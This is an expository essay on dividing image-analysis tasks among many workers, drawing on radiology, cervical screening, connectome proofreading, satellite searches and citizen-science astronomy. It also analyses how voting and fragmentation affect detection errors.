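Besides showing readers a whole image for half a second, too briefly to search it, researchers have given radiologists time to search but only part of the image. According to Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, radiologists fail to report up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest films, such as nodules (small round spots that can be a sign of lung cancer). Eye-tracking showed that radiologists leave large areas of a film unexamined. Researchers tried cutting the film into sections because this might force radiologists to look everywhere.

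The same researchers had tested this idea in *Global and segmented search for lung nodules of different edge gradients* (1980). Radiologists looked for nodules on complete films or on films divided into six sections, which they viewed one at a time. They found no more nodules with the divided films than with the complete ones but raised 37% more false alarms, so they performed worse overall.

Better coverage could have helped with only a minority of misses. In the eye-tracking work, radiologists never looked near 30% of the nodules they missed. They looked at the other 70% but did not report them.

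Carmody and colleagues thought the extra false alarms arose because radiologists could not compare a suspicious spot with the rest of the chest. The end of a rib or a blood vessel can look like a nodule, and the best way to tell them apart is to compare the spot with other ribs and vessels in the same person. One radiologist in the 1980 experiment, who often switched back and forth between two sections before deciding about an ambiguous spot, raised about as many false alarms with sections as with whole films.

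In the 1981 experiments, Carmody and colleagues looked for direct evidence of such comparisons. They added an artificial nodule to each of 24 normal films and asked radiologists to rate how visible it was. Three experienced readers then stared at a marked spot while a film appeared for up to 0.48 seconds, and said whether there was a nodule there. At the longest exposure, they detected all of the most visible nodules but only 53% of the least visible. Exposures longer than 0.18 seconds made no difference, which suggested to Carmody and colleagues that the missing information was elsewhere on the film. However, looking at the spot alone for much longer than half a second might still have helped.

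Next, they tracked the eyes of four radiologists who were free to search. They counted a comparison whenever a radiologist looked at a nodule, then at a distant part of the film, then back at the nodule. Radiologists made comparisons for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence, and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. Comparing did not always lead to the right answer. A radiologist who compares a real nodule with a blood vessel may wrongly decide that they are the same thing.

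If Carmody and colleagues are right, a worker with one section of a film mainly lacks something to compare it with. The worker does not need to know how the sections fit together, so the problem differs from the loss of configural information in a jumbled picture. A few examples of normal ribs and vessels from the same patient might be enough. A scheme could include them with every section or, as in message passing, let workers ask for another section when they are unsure.

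### Untrained workers and a virtual colon

In some images, each piece shows enough of the surrounding tissue for comparison. In a virtual colonoscopy, a computer turns a CT scan into a three-dimensional model of the colon, and a radiologist moves through it on a screen, looking for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A polyp sticks out from the wall, so someone who sees a short stretch of colon can compare the bump with the normal folds around it.

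Ronald Summers at the US National Institutes of Health wanted to know why radiologists often ignored correct warnings from polyp-detecting software. NIH recounts that radiologists were too busy for the necessary experiments, so Summers recruited members of the public online. Nguyen and colleagues asked these workers to separate real polyps from false alarms. The radiology trade press report *Mob rule* (AuntMinnie, 2012) says that, with minimal training, the workers did about as well as the software on polyps of 6 millimetres or more. McKenna, Wang and colleagues (2012) then compared different ways of presenting 600 possible polyps to workers.

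In these experiments the software had already searched the whole colon, and people judged only the places it had picked out. Park, Mirhosseini and colleagues (2016) did not use software to preselect places in *Crowdsourcing for Identification of Polyp-Free Segments in Virtual Colonoscopy Videos*. They recorded eight flights through the colons of two patients and cut the videos into 163 clips of about 12 seconds, each overlapping the next by two seconds. After two short training videos, 144 workers on Mechanical Turk each watched 20 clips and said whether they saw a possible polyp. A clip counted as positive if at least half of its viewers said yes.

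| | Clips with a polyp correctly flagged | Clips without a polyp correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers from workers | 68% | 75% |
| Vote among workers | 80% (12 of 15) | 86% (128 of 148) |
| One trained radiologist | 87% (13 of 15) | 87% (129 of 148) |

Voting brought the workers' performance close to that of the radiologist, who watched the same clips. The comparison does not show how well a radiologist would do with the complete videos and the other views that hospital software provides.

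Cutting the video into clips caused some of the misses, because a polyp might appear only in the first or last few frames of a clip, where it was hard to recognise. All 15 viewers of one such clip said there was no polyp. But the fly-through was slow enough for each polyp to appear in at least two consecutive clips, and the vote always flagged at least one of them. If misses were independent, the vote would miss both clips in a pair about 4% of the time. Overlap can lower that rate, because a polyp at the very edge of one clip is usually well inside the next.

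Park and colleagues estimated that a radiologist could skip the 80% of clips that the crowd had cleared. This estimate is based on very little evidence, because the experiment included only two patients, each with one polyp. The workers also saw polyps unusually often, in roughly 22% of the clips they watched. They were supposed to receive clips at random, but each clip with a polyp had about 43 viewers and each clip without one had about 15. People who go through hundreds of clips without seeing a polyp might pay less attention.

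### Cervical smears read from selected fields

Cervical screening has provided a much larger test of partial views. A laboratory spreads cells from the cervix on a glass slide, and a screener looks for abnormal cells under a microscope. In the 1990s, companies began developing machines that scan the slide first and guide the screener to the most suspicious places.

Two such systems were in use when the English screening programme tested the idea in Manchester. The ThinPrep system shows the screener 22 fields of view, and the FocalPoint system shows 10. If every field looks normal, the screener can sign off the slide without looking at the rest. If any looks suspicious, the screener examines the whole slide.

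*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared assisted reading with ordinary reading in a randomised trial with samples from more than 73,000 women. The laboratory read about a third of the slides only in the ordinary way and the other 48,271 both ways. When a slide was read both ways, the woman's care was based on the worse result. Women with a worrying result had a closer examination, so the researchers could compare the readings with actual disease. The main measure was how many cases of CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer) each method detected.

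In *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues report that automation-assisted reading detected 8% fewer cases than manual reading (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%). They assumed that manual reading detects 79% of cases, so out of 1,000 women with disease, it would find 790 and assisted reading about 727. Assisted reading was better at clearing healthy women, but by less than 1%.

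In most missed cases, the machines had selected fields containing the abnormal cells, but the screener failed to recognise them. Many of the slides caught only by ordinary reading had low-grade abnormalities, which are harder to recognise than severe ones.

Kitchener and colleagues report that screeners found assisted reading more monotonous, so their attention may have slipped. The screeners also could no longer compare cells with the others on the slide, much as the radiologists could not compare what they saw with the rest of the chest. The trial did not separate these explanations.

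Radiologists who saw sections of a film, however, raised more false alarms, while screeners who saw selected fields missed more disease. The rule for examining the whole slide may explain part of the difference. A screener who suspects a cell can compare it with everything else on the slide before reporting it, which prevents false alarms. But the rule doesn't help with a cell that the screener passes over. Any scheme that lets workers ask for more information has the same weakness, because only a worker who already has doubts will ask.

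Screeners could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines, but the equipment was so expensive that finding each case still cost almost the same, at £2,892 with assistance and £2,838 without. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting assisted reading.

They were more positive about letting the FocalPoint machine clear slides by itself. It marked 22% of its slides as needing no human review, and these contained only 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+. Among routine screening samples, the share was below 1%. The machine had rated these slides the safest, so its success does not mean it would have read the difficult ones better than people did. But it had scanned each of the cleared slides in full.

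### Why other studies found gains

Most earlier studies had found better results with the machines. Kitchener and colleagues list one in which assisted reading identified 85.3% of slides with severe abnormalities, compared with 65.7% for ordinary reading. In others, the number of severe abnormalities that laboratories reported rose by 38% or 54% after they introduced a machine.

Many of these studies were weak tests. Some compared groups of women from different periods, or compared modern slides read with a machine against older types of slide read without one. Others counted abnormal reports without checking how many of the women had disease. A laboratory can report more abnormalities simply because its staff have become quicker to suspect them.

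Small numbers cause problems too. Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, reviewed 1,500 slides and found 20% more severe abnormalities with the machine. Severe abnormalities are rare in screening, so the rise could be as small as from five slides to six.

Newer programs use neural networks, and the evidence for them is stronger. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020) describes a study of about 700,000 women in which reading with AI detected more CIN2+ than ordinary reading, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a later randomised trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* (2024), the AUC for abnormal slides of any grade was 0.944 for a program alone,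 0.959 for specialists alone, and 0.995 for specialists using the program. The combination can do better than either alone because people and programs make partly different mistakes.

*Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) describes computer-assisted screening as equal to ordinary screening on average, with results that vary between studies. Some of that variation may come from what the reader sees. Hologic's Genius system, which American regulators cleared in 2024, replaces the microscope with a gallery of small pictures of cells chosen by a neural network. Each picture shows less of a cell's surroundings than a microscope's field of view does, so the reader depends even more on recognising the cell in isolation.

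Another solution is to prepare the slide so that a single cell contains clearer evidence. A dual stain colours two proteins, p16 and Ki-67, which healthy cells rarely produce at the same time. A reader can look for cells with both colours instead of judging whether a cell's shape is slightly unusual. *Closing the Automation Gap* (2025) tested an automatic tile classifier on such slides and found that it detected as much disease as people did and raised fewer false alarms. The classifier was already almost perfect on single tiles, so the developers expected little benefit from a more complicated way of combining them.

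### The gorilla in the lung scan

In the MAVARIC trial, screeners overlooked abnormal cells that were in front of them. People who can see the whole image can also miss something much larger. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. As *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts, the last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five of the images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

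This failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on another task is called inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the untrained people who tried the same task saw the gorilla either, so training did not cause it. The effect also occurs with findings that matter to patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five studies of radiologists, some of which used such findings, including a large breast mass in a scan taken for another reason.

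The radiologists were looking for bright nodules, so they had good reason to ignore the dark gorilla. A worker who saw only a fragment would probably do no better if still asked whether it contained a nodule. Cutting the scan into nodule-sized pieces would make things worse, because each piece would show only a patch of dark grey. The worker would have a better chance with a larger piece and a more open question, such as whether anything looks strange.

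The combiner matters as well. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, or one in six. If readers notice it independently at that rate, the chance that at least one reader in a group of n does so is

1 − (5/6)^n

which passes 50% with four readers and 90% with 13. But a majority vote, like the one Park and colleagues used for polyps, would have discarded the gorilla, because 20 of the 24 readers had nothing to report.

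## Tracing neurons through a brain scan cut into blocks

Researchers trace neurons through brain images to build a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. No person could look through all the images, so researchers cut them into blocks. An abnormality in a chest film or cervical smear may fit inside one fragment, but a neuron is too long for that, so they follow its thin branches from one block to the next.

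*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes MICrONS, a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. Five electron microscopes took roughly six months to photograph 26,652 slices of it, and the raw images fill two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. A neural network then grouped the voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, into supervoxels, small clumps that each probably belong to one cell.

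Someone still has to decide which supervoxels join up. This is a question of connectedness, which workers can't settle by voting on what each sees in a small window, so they have to pass information from block to block.

### Colouring one branch in one cube

EyeWire is an online game that divides the work of tracing neurons among volunteers. Sebastian Seung's laboratory, then at MIT, launched it in 2012 with images of a mouse's retina. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) explains how it works.

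A player receives a cube 256 voxels wide, or about 4.5 micrometres according to NIH. One piece of a neuron, the seed, is already coloured. The player scrolls through the cube, clicks on every supervoxel that seems to continue the same neuron, and submits the result. Usually five to ten players colour each cube, and a program counts their answers as votes on each supervoxel, giving less weight to players who have been inaccurate. Wherever the agreed branch leaves the cube, another program opens the next cube with a new seed.

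Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so players earn points for choosing the same supervoxels as other players. The combined answer was much more accurate than any individual's. Balkam explains in *How Do We Get From One Cube To A Complete Neuron?* that a cube is never quite finished, because later players may find a missing piece or show that an accepted one was wrong. When a cell's growth slows, scientists who know roughly what it should look like decide whether it is complete.

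The work takes far more practice than labelling squares of a photograph. Players kept improving over tens of hours and hundreds of cubes. More than 100,000 people had registered by 2014, but the top 100 had completed about half of all the cubes.

### What the players helped to find

To learn how the retina detects the direction of movement, Kim and colleagues studied starburst amacrine cells, whose branches spread out from a central cell body. Each branch responds more strongly to something moving outwards along it than to something moving inwards, but the bipolar cells that feed signals into it have no such preference.

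Kim and colleagues reconstructed 79 starburst cells and 195 bipolar cells, and found that one type of bipolar cell mostly touches a starburst cell's branches near the cell body, while another touches them further out. Earlier experiments had shown that the inner type responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than the outer type. Something moving outwards triggers the slow inner cells first and the fast outer cells afterwards, so at the right speed their signals arrive together and add up. Movement inwards triggers the fast cells first, and the signals arrive too far apart to add up. The evidence for this wiring is indirect, because the staining did not show synapses (the junctions where neurons exchange signals) and the researchers had to measure areas of contact instead.

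EyeWire's *Gamers map neural circuit that “sees” motion* credits 2,183 players with helping to reconstruct the starburst cells. Volunteers worked on 29 of the 79 cells and paid laboratory workers on 59, including nine that both groups reconstructed. The bipolar cells were too irregular and too poorly stained for experts or volunteers to trace accurately inside EyeWire's cubes. Laboratory workers traced them accurately in blocks with about 100 times the volume, so part of the difficulty was that the cubes showed too little of the surroundings.

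### Splits, merges and long chains

Tracing can go wrong by splitting one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or by joining pieces of different neurons (a merge error).

Merges do more damage because of how the software defines a cell. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores supervoxels as points in a network and treats all the points connected by links as one cell. A single wrong link between two neurons therefore fuses them, including branches far from the mistake. Before correction, MICrONS contained 7,050 objects that together held 17,753 neurons, about a fifth of all the neurons its developers eventually separated.

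Even very accurate workers will make mistakes over a long enough chain. Suppose they follow a branch correctly across each boundary with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the branch survives n boundaries intact is

p^n

With 99.9% accuracy and 500 boundaries, this is 0.999^500, or about 61%. At 99% accuracy it would be less than 1%, and at 99.99% about 95%.

If all the mistakes are splits, the workers still keep everything before the first break, which in the 99.9% example is about 79% of the branch on average. Merges can cause errors throughout the whole map. In a simple model where each neuron has an average of three wrong links to randomly chosen neurons, about 94% of the neurons end up joined into a single object.

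Voting can raise the accuracy at each boundary. If nine players were each right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 99.9% of the time. A branch that crosses 500 boundaries would then have a 64% chance of being traced correctly across all of them. With five players, the chance would be only about 1%.

But players can make the same mistake when the image itself is misleading. Starburst branches are so thin that poor staining can make them seem to end, and dark patches inside them can look like the edge of a cell. When two laboratory workers traced the same block, most of their disagreements came from carelessness and were easy to resolve, but a few came from ambiguous images.

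Novices often stopped tracing too early at such places. Experts knew that most cubes contain no branch endings, so they searched harder for a continuation. A worker can use this fact about the whole neuron without seeing all of it.

A merge, in which players follow a false link into another neuron, is harder to notice from inside a cube. The next cube opens with a piece of the wrong neuron as its seed. The next group can trace that piece perfectly and agree completely, so the vote won't reveal the error. Ought saw the same danger in long chains of small steps.

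### Errors that only the whole cell reveals

EyeWire therefore also has a view of the whole neuron in three dimensions. A false branch that looks ordinary in each cube becomes obvious in this view once it is long enough, and players report it. Laboratory experts, who play under the name GrimReaper, can overrule the vote, cut off the false branch and extend branches that stopped too soon. They had to correct only 8% of the starburst cubes, but that is 160 corrections for a cell that runs through 2,000 cubes. Kim and colleagues concluded that their experience does not support replacing experts with a crowd.

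Other projects also check neurons' shapes. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which covers the hemibrain, a large part of a fruit fly's brain, people checked each supposed neuron for an unusual shape that might indicate a merge. In 2020, the team considered this much easier for people than for machines. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, reviewers checked all 18,667 axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals) in a block of tissue for implausible shapes.

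People can take in the whole cell because the three-dimensional picture shows only the surface of one neuron and leaves out almost all the original data. Nobody could draw it until software and earlier workers had joined the pieces. The picture also helps people choose fragments, since they need to return to the original images only where the shape looks wrong.

Shape checks are worse at finding splits. Kim and colleagues note that a missing branch is harder to detect than an extra one, although in starburst cells it leaves a gap in a fairly regular outline. The method also relies on knowing what neurons normally look like. Kim and colleagues discarded 16 supposed bipolar cells that did not fit the expected depths or spacing, because these might have been errors or cells of another kind. That was reasonable, but the same check could discard a real neuron with an unusual shape.

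### FlyWire and MICrONS

The fruit fly project FlyWire let proofreaders view whole cells from the start. A neural network divided the entire brain into supposed neurons. Proofreaders then inspected each one in three dimensions, attached missing pieces and removed pieces that belonged to other cells. To separate cells that were wrongly joined, a proofreader marks a few points on each side, and a program works out which links to cut. According to *CAVE*, correcting an automatic reconstruction is 10 to 100 times faster than tracing neurons by hand.

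*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of professional proofreaders, who learned to recognise the shapes that false merges and splits produce, even when they did not know what type of cell they were looking at. They practised on an average of more than 200 cells before they could edit the real map. FlyWire also invited EyeWire's top 100 players to take part.

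The finished map has 139,255 neurons and took 3,013,513 edits. From a sample of timed tasks, Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated 79 seconds per edit. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that comes to

3,013,513 × 79 / (3,600 × 2,000) = 33 person-years

or a little under half an hour per neuron. The hemibrain had taken 50 person-years for about 20,000 largely complete neurons.

Expert proofreaders tested the result by rechecking 826 randomly chosen neurons, mixed in with others that looked suspicious. The original versions scored 99.2% on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly included volume. This score does not include errors that both rounds of proofreading missed, and it gives little weight to the smallest twigs, where most neurons receive their signals. Only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses were attached to a proofread neuron, and raising that to 50% would have required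 checking more than 700,000 more fragments.

FlyWire's analyses count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. This threshold guards against isolated mistakes in detecting synapses, but much less against merges, which can move many synapses to the wrong neuron at once. Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) report in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* that more than 10,000 pairs of neurons in MICrONS originally seemed to share four or more synapses, and that automatic proofreading identified about 97% of these pairs as merge errors.

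MICrONS is much less complete than FlyWire. By September 2024 it had 84,035 individually separated neurons and 1,046,656 edits, but proofreaders had cleaned the axons of only 1,433 neurons, and had extended some much further than others. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. Programs made more than 164,000 of the edits. If proofreaders made the rest at 500 a week each, the work so far would have taken roughly 35 person-years. At that rate, proofreading all 84,035 axons would take about 340 to 3,400 person-years.

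### Automatic proofreading

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) call the cost of manual proofreading the main obstacle to larger maps. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the checks that people make on whole cells.

Celii and colleagues' program, NEURD, turns each neuron into a tree of unbranched segments and looks for patterns that suggest a merge, such as a sudden change in width between neighbouring segments or an axon branch that doubles back sharply towards the cell body. It removes everything beyond the suspected error. When people checked its most reliable types of edit, they agreed with 99% of its cuts between axons and 95% of its cuts between axons and dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Celii and colleagues applied nearly 150,000 such edits to MICrONS without checking each one. People still made the decisions for objects that contained several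 whole neurons, but NEURD's suggestions made this work more than three times as fast.

They also tested the full set of rules, including the less reliable ones, on the axons of 122 neurons that people had already proofread.

| Synapses assigned to the axons | Before NEURD | After NEURD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,636 | 2,216 |
| False | 24,754 | 324 |
| Share that were correct | 13% | 87% |

NEURD removed almost all the false synapses, but also 39% of the correct ones. Celii and colleagues consider this worthwhile for many analyses, because an incomplete map is still useful if what remains is a representative sample. But the losses may not be random, since NEURD's shape rules are more likely to remove branches from neurons with unusual shapes. Because NEURD only removes material, people or other programs still have to repair splits.

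Newer systems judge possible joins as well as cuts. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* describes an AI system that proposes ways to assemble fragments and scores how plausible the resulting shapes are. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method on axons in mouse cortex. Its developers calculate that people could proofread up to 84 times as fast as previously estimated.

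For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on brains from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies, and trained one network to correct both splits and merges. The network uses the three-dimensional shape of the pieces and the microscope images, and a summary of the paper reports that it reaches human-level accuracy. That accuracy is for single decisions, so errors can still build up over the hundreds of decisions that one axon may require.

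People still do much of the work on finished maps. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 proofreaders spent a total of about 44 person-years over three years on a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research cut reconstruction errors by 4.4% by adding artificial neuron shapes to the training data, and estimated in 2026 that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take nearly 3,600 person-years, more than 100 times as much as FlyWire.

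## Searching telescope and satellite images in pieces

Searching in pieces works better for a missing boat than for a neuron, because the whole boat fits inside one small square of a satellite photograph. The difficulty is that almost all the other squares contain nothing of interest.

### Missing boats and planes

The computer scientist Jim Gray sailed out of San Francisco alone on 28 January 2007 and did not return. His friends obtained satellite and aerial images of the sea, and engineers at Amazon cut them into tiles for volunteers on Mechanical Turk. According to MIT Technology Review's *People-Powered Search*, each tile covered 300 by 300 metres, and more than 12,000 volunteers looked through 560,000 images in five days. Spatially Adjusted's *Amazon Mechanical Turk Task for the Jim Gray Search* reproduces the volunteers' instructions, which described the boat as a white or nearly white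 object about 10 pixels long and 4 wide. Volunteers were to mark an image if they were unsure.

*Turkers Working Hard on the Search for Jim Gray* (All Things Distributed, 2007) reports that Mechanical Turk volunteers marked more than 2,000 images in less than two days. A second group with some experience of image analysis reviewed the highest-scoring tiles, and two specialists then judged the best candidates independently of each other. *Searching For Jim Gray* (Hellerstein and Tennenhouse, 2011) reports that only two targets passed, one of them first flagged by the volunteers. Oceanographers estimated where each had drifted, and planes searched those areas. The second flight found a few fishing vessels of about the right size, one of which may have been the target, but nobody ever found Gray's boat.

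Many of the later reviewers were astronomers, who were used to looking for oddities in pictures of the sky. They checked one tile every four seconds, and their tiles were three or four times as large as the volunteers'. A volunteer took 20 to 30 seconds over a task of a few small tiles. If each task had five tiles, an astronomer covered roughly four times as much sea as a volunteer in the same time. The astronomers also discussed their best finds at the end of each shift and adjusted what they reported. Hellerstein and Tennenhouse conclude that they greatly outperformed the volunteers, but the difference was mainly in speed. Nobody could measure which group was more likely to recognise the boat, because there was no boat to find.

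Seven months later, the adventurer Steve Fossett took off from a ranch in Nevada and disappeared. AWS's *Help Find Steve Fossett* describes tiles 85 metres across, in which the plane would be 21 pixels long with a 30-pixel wingspan. Five to ten people were to view each tile. Software compared their answers, and experts saw the share of viewers who had flagged each image. According to AWS's *Update on the Search for Steve Fossett (Update 3)*, this narrowed hundreds of thousands of images to less than 0.03% of the total.

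About 50,000 people took part in the online search for Fossett's plane, but Techdirt's *Online Search For Fossett A Waste Of Time?* (2007) reports that search teams complained of wasting time on false leads. Some volunteers had bypassed the official process and sent tips directly to an officer of the Civil Air Patrol, which was running the search. Many had mistaken the search aircraft for Fossett's plane.

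A year later, a hiker found some of Fossett's belongings, and searchers then found the wreck about 65 miles south of the ranch. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes burnt fragments spread over an area about 107 metres long. A tile 85 metres wide could not have shown the whole area, and the fragments would not have looked like the intact plane in the instructions. A pilot writing for AWS had warned that wreckage usually looks like "random junk". Seeing more of the landscape did not guarantee finding the wreck either, since search crews had flown over the site without noticing it.

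The search teams had also ruled out the radar track that ended a mile from the site, because a witness reported seeing the plane elsewhere at that time. Investigators later learned from a telephone company's log that the witness was wrong by an hour. Having more people look at tiles could not have corrected that mistake.

The largest search of this kind was for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. The satellite company DigitalGlobe put images on its crowdsourcing site, Tomnod, for volunteers to search. EOmag's *Geoint* explains that a program called CrowdRank scored each location by how many people agreed about it, and each volunteer by how often they agreed with others. At least ten people viewed each pixel.

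Accounts of the search's scale differ. GPS World reports eight million volunteers and 18 million tags over 340,000 square kilometres. Maxar, which later ran Tomnod, reports more than ten million people and 14 million tags over more than a million square kilometres. Volunteers placed about one tag for every 55 map views, by Maxar's figures, and none of the tags led to the plane.

GPS World points out that success required the correct area, visible debris and someone to recognise it. The chance of success is therefore

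P(right area) × P(debris visible there) × P(viewers recognise it)

and extra viewers can raise only the last of these. The first images showed the Gulf of Thailand, but the plane had probably flown on for many hours after contact was lost. It is still missing. One search of the seabed ended in January without result, according to AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026), and Schuler's *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (2026) reports that another began in December.

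### Why most tags are false alarms

When a target is very rare, even careful workers produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one tile in 300,000 shows a missing plane. A viewer flags that tile with probability 0.8 and flags an empty tile with probability 0.01. If q is the share of tiles that contain the plane, known as the base rate, then

P(plane, given a flag) = 0.8q / [0.8q + 0.01(1 − q)]

With one viewer per tile, this comes to about one in 3,750. The viewers judge 99% of empty tiles correctly, but there are so many that they still flag 3,000 by mistake.

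A vote should filter out careless mistakes, because ten people will rarely make the same one. But some empty tiles contain a rock or an old wreck that looks like a plane, and these fool most viewers. The table assumes that there are 30 such tiles, that ten people view every tile independently, and that the experts check a tile only if at least five people flag it. The last two rows are alternatives, since there is only one missing plane.

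| What the tile shows | Number of tiles | Chance that one viewer flags it | Expected number sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 299,969 | 1% | 0.007 |
| Something that looks like a plane | 30 | 80% | 29.8 |
| The missing plane, intact | 1 | 80% | 0.99 |
| The missing plane, in pieces | 1 | 20% | 0.03 |

The vote removes almost all the careless mistakes but keeps objects that resemble the target. Fossett's searchers found many of these, and AVweb's *Another Day, Another False Alarm for Fossett Searchers* mentions at least six old wrecks in one week.

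The vote would also miss a plane in pieces about 97% of the time. If two flags were enough, it would catch such a plane 62% of the time, but it would also send the experts about 1,280 tiles showing nothing. That might be acceptable if an expert needs only a few seconds per tile, but much less so if each lead requires a flight over open sea.

### The search for Genghis Khan's tomb

Tomnod grew out of an earlier project in which crowd tagging worked much better. In *Crowdsourcing the Unknown*, Lin, Huynh and colleagues (2014) describe searching satellite images of Mongolia for the tomb of Genghis Khan. Nobody knows what the tomb looks like, so they asked volunteers to look for anything out of the ordinary. They cut about 6,000 square kilometres into 84,183 overlapping tiles, each about 620 by 315 metres, and showed them in random order. Volunteers could place up to five tags on a tile, marking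 roads, rivers, modern structures, ancient structures or "other". More than 10,000 people placed 2.3 million tags.

Two people who notice the same burial mound will not click on exactly the same pixel. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced each tag with a small bell-shaped hump about 20 metres wide, and added up the humps. If the tags are at points x_1 to x_n, and K is the shape of the hump, the level of agreement at point x is

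f(x) = [K(x − x_1) + K(x − x_2) + … + K(x − x_n)] / n

Peaks in f are places that many people tagged. But some tiles had more viewers than others, and a mound might stand out more in one tile than in the next. Neighbouring tiles shared half their area, so Lin and colleagues could compare the scores that the same ground received in each. They then rescaled each tile's scores to match as closely as possible where tiles overlapped, so they could rank the whole region on one scale.

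An expedition visited 100 of the highest-ranked places it could reach and confirmed 55 as sites of archaeological or cultural interest, including Bronze Age burial mounds. The false alarms included a trench for training tank crews and a herder's corral. Nobody has found the tomb. The project did better than the searches for Gray and Fossett partly because its base rate was much higher. The region contained many ancient sites, and finding any of them counted as a success.

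Lin and colleagues also tested a simple form of message passing. After finishing a tile, most volunteers saw the tags that earlier viewers had placed on it, while a randomly chosen group did not. On 100 tiles with confirmed sites, a median of 23.6% of tags from volunteers who saw this feedback fell on something ancient, compared with about 16.7% for those who worked alone. People may have learned from the feedback what to look for. But the expedition had used the crowd's tags to choose where to go, and most of those tags presumably came from people who received feedback, so the test may favour that group.

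Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking places by agreement gives almost no influence to a sincere tag that nobody else supports, even if the person who placed it noticed something real.

### Objects the questions left out

Galaxy Zoo, an astronomy website launched in 2007, showed each volunteer one galaxy at a time and asked set questions about its shape, such as whether it was a spiral. The Dutch schoolteacher Hanny van Arkel was classifying a spiral galaxy when she noticed a strange glowing cloud beside it. None of the available answers covered the cloud, so she asked about it on the project's forum.

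*Galaxy Zoo* (2011), a review of the project, notes that van Arkel was not the first volunteer to see the cloud "but the first to ask about it". The others had presumably answered the question about the galaxy and moved on. A majority vote among them would have described the spiral correctly but missed the cloud, much as it would have discarded the gorilla in the lung scan.

The cloud became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object". *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2009), which van Arkel co-authored, proposed that it was a light echo, gas still glowing from an earlier burst of light. The source was probably a quasar, an extremely bright galactic centre powered by a black hole. According to *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop* (2011), the quasar was shining about 100,000 years ago and has since stopped. The cloud therefore makes sense only together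 with the galaxy next to it, and a tile cut tightly around either one would have hidden the connection.

Galaxy Zoo volunteers also discovered the Green Peas, small round galaxies that look green because their oxygen glows strongly. One volunteer's report was enough for van Arkel's cloud, but a single green dot might be a star or a fault in the image, so volunteers had to compare what they had seen. They collected examples in a forum thread until it was clear that the dots had something in common, and astronomers eventually identified about 250 Green Peas among roughly a million galaxies.

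### A star's record cut into stretches

Planet Hunters, which began in 2010, divided its data by time. The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half hour for four years. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, usually for a few hours, and the dip repeats once per orbit. Volunteers saw about 30 days of one star's record and marked any dips.

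No single stretch can show a period longer than itself. In 2012, two volunteers found a planet that crosses in front of its star about every 137 days. If the dips are P days apart and a stretch lasts W days, with W shorter than P, the share of stretches that contain a dip is

W / P = 30 / 137 = 22%

Four years contain about 49 stretches. Roughly 11 would show one dip each and the other 38 would show none, so a vote on whether the star has a planet would fail by a wide margin.

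It would be enough for workers to report the date of each dip. With three dates, a combiner can check whether

t_2 − t_1 = t_3 − t_2

and so whether the dips repeat regularly. On the Planet Hunters forum, volunteers could do this themselves by looking up the star's other stretches.

Reporting the dates of dips does not help when the dips are too shallow for any worker to notice. Software that has the whole record can line up the repeated dips and average them. Independent evidence adds up as it does for patches of a mammogram, so ten dips that are each twice as strong as the noise combine into a signal about 6.3 (2 × √10) times as strong as the noise. Workers could contribute only by sending their measurements, because each would truthfully report seeing no dip.

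Kepler's software searched for dips that repeated at regular intervals, so it could miss irregular ones. Volunteers noticed that the star KIC 8462852 dimmed irregularly, by about 15% in 2011 and by up to 22% almost two years later. A Jupiter-sized planet would block only about 1% of a Sun-like star's light. Some of the dips lasted for days, and one episode lasted about 80 days, longer than any stretch of data that a volunteer saw.

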